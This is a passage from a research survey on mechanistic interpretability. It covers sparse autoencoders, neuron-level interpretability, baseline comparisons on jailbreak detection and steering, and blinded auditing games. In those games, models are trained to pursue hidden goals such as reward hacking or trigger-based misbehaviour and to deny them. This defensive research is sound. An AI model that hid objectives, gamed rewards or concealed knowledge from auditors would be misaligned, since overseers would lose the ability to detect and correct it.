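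The main part of the prediction therefore came true, but legible features alone are weaker evidence than they seem. The loss rewards sparsity, so the only real test is whether people can make sense of the features. Even that test may be too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that sparse autoencoders give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some appeared significant by chance.

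The random-network result has a different explanation from the salmon result. Passages about bridges already share words, and even untrained layers preserve some of that pattern, so the dictionary may be describing the text rather than anything the network learned. Méloux and colleagues extend the warning to some causal methods. But steering could not make a network with random weights say that it was a bridge, so this objection weakens the steering result much less than it weakens the ratings.

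### Problems with the dictionaries

Researchers first found that the sparsity penalty causes autoencoders to understate feature strengths, a problem they call shrinkage. They largely dealt with it by changing the design, for example by fixing the number of active features instead of penalising their total strength. Later problems were more serious because they raised doubts about whether there is a single correct list of features to recover.

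One of these is feature splitting. When Anthropic's researchers gave their small model a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 features they found three, one mainly for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode readable text. But features from larger dictionaries don't always behave like finer versions of features from small ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that a feature for "Einstein" could be broken down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

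Feature absorption is worse, because it leaves a gap that someone reading the labels won't notice. Suppose a network has one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles, for the word "short". On the word "short", a dictionary that contains both directions activates each at strength 1 and incurs a penalty of 2λ. Another dictionary could contain an entry that points halfway between the two. It reconstructs the same vector with that one entry at strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "begins with S" feature fires on "snake" and "summer" but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues found this kind of gap in real dictionaries in 2024. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and its top-activating examples would not reveal them.

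Some properties also need more than one direction. Several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The network that learned modular addition used circles too, and neither the cosine nor the sine of an angle means much without the other. A sparse autoencoder has to cover a circle with several separate entries, and researchers have no general way to tell which entries belong together.

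The dictionary also misses part of the activation. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's copy usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the damage as a small rise in loss, which hides its size. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since early improvements take little computing power. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert loss into computing power accurately, and thought the tool could be useful anyway. Still, a model's hidden aim could be in the missing part as easily as anywhere else.

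All of this is hard to settle without an agreed definition of a feature. If a feature is whatever a sparse autoencoder finds, then whether base64 was one feature or three depends on the size of the dictionary, and the claim that networks are made of features becomes a claim about the autoencoder rather than the network. If it is instead something the network really uses, researchers need a way to identify it that doesn't depend on the autoencoder, and they haven't agreed on one.

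### Sharkey's two waves and a crisis

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) applies Kuhn's scheme to this history. In that scheme, normal research accumulates anomalies until a crisis leads to a new paradigm. Sharkey, who helped develop sparse autoencoders and later worked at Goodfire, calls the smaller shifts within the field "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers worked to show that networks contain structure that people can interpret. Polysemantic neurons ended that wave. The second began in 2022 with superposition and sparse dictionaries. By 2025 it was also in crisis, especially, in Sharkey's account, after Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical task.

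On this account the field always had a paradigm, because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older movement that modelled the mind with networks. Neuroscientists had been describing cells that respond to mixtures of things, which they called "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998, and had used sparse dictionaries since the 1990s. The second wave therefore borrowed its two main ideas and loses some credit for originality. It still deserves credit for its predictions, since nobody had previously tested whether a sparse dictionary would find a feature for a bridge in a language model.

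Several commenters disputed this account of where the ideas came from. One with a background in neuroscience replied that the borrowed ideas date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and AI were hardly separate, and that almost every experimental science involves switching a part off to see what changes. Another complained that the history leaves out the older research on explainable AI, and called the failure of the dictionaries "unsurprising". If people outside the programme did expect the failure, then researchers inside it were slow to learn from their rivals. But the commenter did not name anyone who had predicted it, and may have been judging in hindsight.

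Kuhn treats a crisis as a normal stage, so a field in crisis can still be healthy. Lakatos would judge the field by how researchers responded to its anomalies. Sharkey notes that they had proposed partial solutions to several, but these either contradicted one another or did not address the remaining anomalies. By Lakatos's standard, the theory of features was mostly accommodating failures by 2025. The experiments built on it did better. Circuit tracing depends on sparse features, despite their faults, and it led to the discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, which Sharkey also counts as progress.

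### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey and his colleagues propose to take apart the weights instead of the activations. They write the whole list of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ

There are endless ways to split a network's weights into components, so the method adds three requirements. The components must sum to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Under the second requirement, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to delete it on a prompt about tax law without changing the answer.

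In theory, this removes several anomalies at once. The components must add up to a fixed total, which limits how finely anyone can split them, whereas an autoencoder can keep dividing features as its dictionary grows. Whatever the researcher hasn't explained is still in the sum, so nothing can go missing. A feature is also defined, as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Because a mechanism may need two dimensions, circular features are no longer a special case.

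The proposal would change more than the protective belt. Sharkey says that mechanisms, not features, are the fundamental units of networks. If researchers accept this, they will give up part of what Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 but keep the belief that networks divide into parts that people can understand.

Adam Shai, another researcher, objected in the comments that the argument works almost as well with "activation" in place of "parameter", and asked what was new. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition was not yet a new wave, and that it would naturally resemble the methods it was designed to repair. Another reader wondered what happens if most of the weights end up in one large component that nobody can explain. The components would still add up to the original weights, but researchers would understand very little of the network. A third suggested that two unrelated mechanisms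 may each need the full value of the same weight. With enough overlap, the only valid decomposition would have a single component, the original network.

These objections are useful because they describe how the approach could fail. In early tests, the method recovered the mechanisms of toy networks that researchers already understood, but it needed a lot of computation and careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) reduced both problems and handled slightly larger, though still small, networks. The revised theory makes many testable claims, but researchers have confirmed them only in cases where they already knew the answer, so the worry about overlapping mechanisms remains open for large language models.

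### The return to neurons

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, questioned the dictionaries from a different side. An MLP sublayer with neuron activations a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on produces the output

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed vector that belongs to one neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons had used the entries of this sum as the "neurons". Every entry is a mixture of contributions from thousands of neurons, so it was bound to look tangled. The researchers used the activations themselves.

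They tested this on grammar in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their influence on that preference, kept the top few, and set the others to their average values. They measured how much of the preference was left with

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the scores of the two verbs, C is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron averaged. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with the chosen neurons, faithfulness is 0.95. Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of ranking closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores.

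Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Lakatos expected a new theory to explain its predecessor's successes, and here the neuron-based account did so without a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The finding means that part of the case for sparse autoencoders rested on an unfair baseline.

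In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the founders, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay for Goodfire. He argues that he and Olah misread their own evidence in 2020. They had assumed that the network stored the car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. When Cammarata looked again, no later neuron retrieved it, and he knows of no other circuit of the kind that superposition requires. He now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary. A shared shape is easy to find after the fact, but this explanation can be tested, because it implies that the neuron should also respond to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars.

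The essay's better evidence comes from retraining. The original team could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata trained versions with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is a good test because the two accounts lead to different predictions, although Cammarata both proposed the theory and judged the neurons.

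Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. The essay's main figure for language models comes from his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, which estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he led at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, so most of the difference must come from newer models, better tools and a different idea of what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. The explanation is plausible for this neuron because one can watch the change happen during training. Without such a history it is less convincing, because one can find a connection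 between almost any two things, and Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on what one counts as one job.

A companion paper from November put the idea at more risk. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set out three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be hopeless units, and tested each on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- Single neurons might matter little by themselves. But when the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested, the loss rose by only 2.9%.
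- A neuron's strongest activations might have too many unrelated causes for any short description. In fact most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.
- Descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. With a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

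The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because telling a passage about Colorado from a random one is easy. Writing new text that beats 10 billion tokens is much harder, and a merely plausible description would not be enough. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

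Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons write instead of what they respond to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automatic description of them had missed the connection. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had said, but these neurons mostly stood for related concepts. A second part tests neurons on safety tasks.

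The revision narrows the superposition hypothesis to one part of the network, the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, all of which write into a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. If most of those neurons have a meaning of their own, there are far more meanings than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Clean neurons are therefore evidence against superposition inside the MLPs and, if anything, evidence for it in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues had trained their dictionaries.

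### The sceptical replies

The neuron results drew criticism within weeks. Chris Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. According to the news summary that collected these reactions, Cammarata replied that his findings are not a full solution and that he doesn't know how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a lot, understanding each neuron may not be enough to understand the model, just as someone could know every word in a language and still be unable to follow an argument in it.

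inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the claim that only a few neurons matter on each token. The paper from Goodfire had tested one model, so this study tested 23, and measured how many neurons each must keep if the loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Because the largest has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed on each token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in the other three families:

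| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Its model sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons, called experts, and to one block that is always on. The original test left the always-on block alone. inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when that block is included.

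These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that control verb agreement, because a circuit for choosing between two verbs can be tiny even if the model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for everything else it has to get right at the same token. But they limit how useful interpretable neurons are for ruling out a hidden aim. In the largest Gemma 3 model, someone would have to check about 286,000 neurons for every token, each of which may be clear by itself, and the number has been rising as models grow.

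The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, such as gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would, a test that a Colorado neuron firing on a page about Colorado would fail.

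The return to neurons has so far added more testable content than the later repairs to sparse autoencoders did, and researchers at three organisations have confirmed different parts of that content. The 90% figure has less support than the rest because it comes from one person's preliminary audit of one model. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the figure.

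## Comparisons with simpler methods on the same tasks

Lakatos judged a programme against its rivals, so an interpretability method has to do something that simpler methods can't, or do the same task better or with fewer resources. A baseline is the simplest rival that a new method ought to beat. For sparse autoencoders, the usual baselines are a linear probe trained on labelled examples and a prompt that asks the model for what the researcher wants. Both take little compute, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs a lot of training before anyone can use it.

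Comparisons with baselines also provide evidence about the science, though less directly. Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers cannot check a dictionary of features directly. They have mostly scored dictionaries on how accurately they reconstruct activations and how few features they need, but a dictionary could do well on both without containing the model's own concepts. If it does contain them, it should make some other task easier. One failure would not refute the dictionary, for the reason Duhem gave: the test also assumes that the task was suitable. But repeated failures are harder to blame on the tasks when researchers chose them because they expected a dictionary to help.

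### Detecting harmful intent

The best-known failure came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it may pick up incidental details of the training examples, such as punctuation. A probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features, each representing a recognisable concept, should be less likely to do so.

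The team worked at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with jailbreaks added, such as an instruction to play a character in a coming-of-age show. Others looked harmful but were not, because an added instruction asked the model only to count the words. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, using jailbreaks and harmless added instructions that were absent from the training data.

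Detectors were compared by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kind of prompt. A probe that used the single best feature of the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and did well on further prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the new kind. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

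This seems to be partly because the autoencoder loses useful information. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on the new prompts. Someone who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the copy kept almost all the relevant information.

Smith and colleagues suggest two other explanations: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as relevant ones. They are no longer sure whether even a perfect dictionary should beat a linear probe at this task. The linear probe was also nearly perfect already, so sparse autoencoders could do worse on this task but not noticeably better.

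This result is a failure for mechanistic interpretability defined narrowly, but a success if the definition is broad enough to include linear probes. The probe's performance surprised the team, which expects such probes to be useful for monitoring advanced models. The team also decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### A larger test with 113 datasets

One task might have been a bad choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. To find conditions in which readable features should help, they gave the probes as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or corrupted up to half of the labels. For eight tasks they also changed the test data, for instance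 by switching to another language.

Their main comparison is between two hypothetical researchers. One can choose among five standard kinds of probe, and the other can also choose probes built on sparse autoencoders. Both pick the method that does best on validation data, which is separate from the test data. If the best standard probe scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the second researcher picks the autoencoder probe and does worse on the test. This design prevents the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

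With plenty of balanced data, the researcher who could also choose autoencoder probes did so on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. With scarce or unbalanced data, autoencoder probes scored best on the validation data more often, on up to 40 tasks, but having them available still didn't improve average performance. Validation data can't guide the choice when the labels are corrupted or the test data differ from the training data, so in those cases the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with a standard one. The autoencoder probe did no better with corrupted labels, and it often did worse when the test data differed.

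The readable features did help the researchers see what had gone wrong. A probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and an obviously irrelevant one for the materials of scientific experiments. On two of the three tasks examined, a probe using only the most relevant feature did better on changed data than one using all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052. Nobody could make this repair by reading the weights of an ordinary probe, but it was a small improvement to a probe that was doing worse than the ordinary one.

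Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology. Their probe used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas many linear probes use only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe does about as well when it also uses the whole prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, calls its results "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier.

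Surprisingly few other published tests had checked whether sparse autoencoders were better than other methods, although researchers had by then published a great many papers on improving them. Kantamneni and colleagues list a few successes. In one, switching off features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. They knew of only two clear failures, one of them an attempt to make a model forget how to build biological weapons. Neel Nanda co-wrote both the Kantamneni study and DeepMind's, so people inside the programme did much of the checking.

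### Steering towards 500 concepts

Detection might be an unfair test of a method whose most famous demonstration was steering a model to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. Christopher Potts, a co-author, later defended interpretability against its sceptics.

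For steering, the model had to answer an ordinary request while bringing in a given concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the request, and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model just repeat the word "bridge". The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept using half of the requests and measured the result on the other half.

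| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

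LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Difference in means is about as simple as a white-box method can be. It takes the average activation over passages that contain the concept and subtracts the average over passages that don't. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detecting and steering, and the team that invented it also designed the benchmark.

An average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the answers steered with a sparse autoencoder failed completely on at least one of the three ratings, because the lowest possible score above zero is 1. The test also favoured the autoencoders, since the researchers drew the 500 concepts from published labels of the autoencoders' own features. The other methods needed 144 labelled examples per concept, but a language model could write all 144 for less than a cent.

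Bad labels explain much of the failure at detection. When the researchers ignored the published labels and instead used examples of each concept to find the feature that best detected it, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often did contain a suitable feature, but an automated system had given the concept's name to a different one. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, because a feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily cause the model to produce it. The linear probe was likewise one of the best methods for detection and nearly the worst for steering.

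### A partial rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders by relying on those labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the others, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. They then steered the larger of the two Gemma models with those features.

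On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Randomly picked features with their published labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so matching features to labels better seems to have made much of the difference. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels, and it still worked better than steering with the features. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature. Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept, so this is probably not why the results differ.

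The rebuttal strengthens the case for sparse autoencoders less than its headline result suggests. It shows that some features in a dictionary steer the model well, and that careful labelling can find them. But the procedure starts from whatever the dictionary represents best, whereas a safety team needs the dictionary to represent the particular behaviour it is worried about. LoRA was also not the strongest competing method in AxBench. The result is more encouraging as science, because removing a filter meant to select features likely to affect the output made little difference. Features chosen only for matching a topic also tended to make the model produce it, which is some evidence that they are part of the model's processing.

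Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. That matters for the science but hardly at all to someone who just wants the better tool. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products.

The strength of a baseline can also change over time. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and worries that methods which read only a model's text will therefore catch less. If so, white-box methods will become more valuable, but this would help linear probes as much as sparse autoencoders, so it would not change which of them to use.

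### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

In AxBench, a method based on word counts detected concepts with a score of 0.914, almost the same as the best-matched autoencoder features, without using the model's activations. Language models had written the test passages, and their choice of words made the concepts easy to identify. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a feature reveals anything about the network.

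A stricter control is to damage the network and see whether the explanation changes. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2020 paper that tested saliency maps this way. The maps often looked sensible, with the bright areas on the object the network had named. But when the researchers set layers of the network to random values, the maps barely changed. A map that stays the same after the network has lost what it learned can't explain what it learned. The bright areas probably followed edges and shapes in the image, which are still there when the network is damaged. Some kinds of saliency map do pass this test, so the result doesn't discredit all of them, but it is a reason to run the control.

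For sparse autoencoders, the equivalent control is to train one on a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues cite reports of plausible features in such networks, so the random network should serve as a baseline. If raters found 70% of features interpretable in a trained model and 60% in a random one, only the ten-point difference could reflect what the model learned, and reporting the 70% alone would greatly exaggerate it. Reconstruction scores need the same comparison. Steering is less exposed to this problem, which is another reason to take AxBench's steering results more seriously than its detection results.

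The choice of text can also mislead researchers. In another case that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, researchers in 2021 looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found a convincing pattern. When they searched a different collection of text, the same neuron responded most to sentences of another kind. They called this an interpretability illusion. It can arise because any one collection covers only some of what a neuron responds to. The sentences that activate a neuron most might all be about injuries in a collection of sports reports, and about knives in a collection of recipes. Someone who saw only the sports reports would confidently label the neuron "injuries".

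According to Shone and Dunlap, this illusion helped to drive researchers away from neurons. But anyone who labels a sparse autoencoder's feature from its top-activating examples in one collection runs the same risk. Researchers can guard against it by testing the label on another collection, or by checking it with steering, as Jørgensen and Hansen did. Both checks take little work, so a paper that does neither deserves less credit.

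### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test the wrong ability. Because the data are labelled, the comparisons measure how well a method finds what researchers already know to look for. A sparse autoencoder, they argue, may reveal something nobody suspected, which a probe can't do and which a safety team needs if it is worried about unknown problems.

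DeepMind's study offers a small example supporting this defence. Early on, one of the autoencoder's features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because the harmless collection included questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. The team corrected this and similar formatting differences before the final comparison. The autoencoder had therefore helped improve the data on which the linear probe beat it, but the published scores don't reflect that. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

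Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws in datasets using an autoencoder. On a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single autoencoder feature was about as accurate as the labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But the autoencoder was helpful rather than necessary, since they could also find flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large body of general text and reading the passages where it scored highest. If a probe has learned to detect question marks, for example, those passages will be full of them.

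These discoveries were also about datasets, whereas a safety team wants to discover things about models. Recognising a hidden aim in a model is much harder than recognising a bad label in a dataset.

A newer method provides better evidence for the defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the descriptions can mention anything without anyone naming concepts in advance. In an automated test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with these descriptions did better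 than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the data used to misalign the model.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description may be fluent but wrong. For this reason, the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. The success also supports the discovery defence more than the programme's hard core. The method reads activations and needs no labels, but it does not divide the network into features or trace a circuit, so on the narrow definition of mechanistic interpretability it is closer to a rival.

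One weakness of this defence as a reply to the earlier failures is that DeepMind's team chose detection because it expected sparse autoencoders to do well there. Anyone who calls detection the wrong test only after seeing the result is adjusting the protective belt. Lakatos accepts such an adjustment if it leads to a new prediction, and this one predicts that people searching for an unknown problem will find it more often with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary than with the best alternative that also needs no labels. Blinded audits can test this.

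### Neurons as tools

If individual neurons are as readable as several teams argued in the autumn of 2026, researchers may not need to train a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on models with public weights. They selected neurons based on what activates each one and what it adds to the model's output, using either a simple search for similar descriptions or a Claude agent. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

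The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with thousands of labelled examples of an attack should therefore train a classifier. When a new kind of attack appears and nobody has collected examples yet, the fairer comparison is with keyword search, which the neurons generally outperformed.

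The researchers steered the model with the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, and this worked about as well as trained methods. Sparse autoencoders did worse in AxBench, but the two studies used different tests, so their scores don't establish which is better. The practical advantage of using neurons is that they are already part of the model, which avoids the training that the other methods need.

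The study also tested whether neurons can help with auditing. The researchers took models fine-tuned to behave badly, for example only when a particular trigger appears, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour without labelled examples of it, which gives some support to the discovery defence. However, the method requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and it would help less with a problem the original model already had.

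Another experiment concerned unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. A drop in the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped giving the answers. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, apparently through something like a backdoor, and that examining neurons helps to show how. An attacker might then be able to bring the knowledge back. Instead of examining neurons, a tester could try to recover the knowledge by retraining the model, but a successful recovery would not explain how the model had hidden it.

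## Blinded tests on models with planted goals

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden goal or habit and to deny having it. Other investigators, who aren't told what it is, examine the model and try to find out. The first team knows the answer, so it can count how often the investigators are right, which nobody can do reliably for an ordinary commercial model.

Auditing games test for something closer to the benefits Amodei promised than tests of detecting jailbreaks or steering a model towards "baseball" do, because the auditor has no labelled examples and must work out what might be wrong before testing for it. The games also test the claim, made in defence of sparse autoencoders, that a dictionary of features helps people find problems they hadn't thought to look for.

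### The first game and its reruns

Most later games follow the design that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in training instead of what the developers wanted the score to measure. They did this with documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal its objective. Three of the four blinded teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

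The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. Auditors vary in skill, and nobody can play the same game again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can replay the game with no memory of the answer. In July 2025, its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

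The interpretability tools and the data search were both important for winning, so it was unclear what the tools could do without the data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) largely answers this. The target in this game was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditor had to find the single motivation behind them. Earlier interpretability tools had helped the auditor trace the habits to the training data that caused them. That approach would help little if the harmful data were very rare or if no particular data were responsible.

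The researchers then removed access to the training data. An auditor using natural language autoencoders, the tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that turns activations into sentences, identified the planted motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The older tools therefore contributed very little once the auditor could no longer use them to search the training data.

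### A benchmark of 56 models

A tool might work on one planted goal and fail on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some defer to users who are wrong, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two kinds of training against confession. The team planted behaviours with either sample conversations that showed them or 40,000 invented documents that described them. They trained every model on replies that gave nothing away, and half also learned from confessions marked as bad examples, which made them harder to audit.

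The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in each condition it had at most one extra tool. At the end it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
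| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
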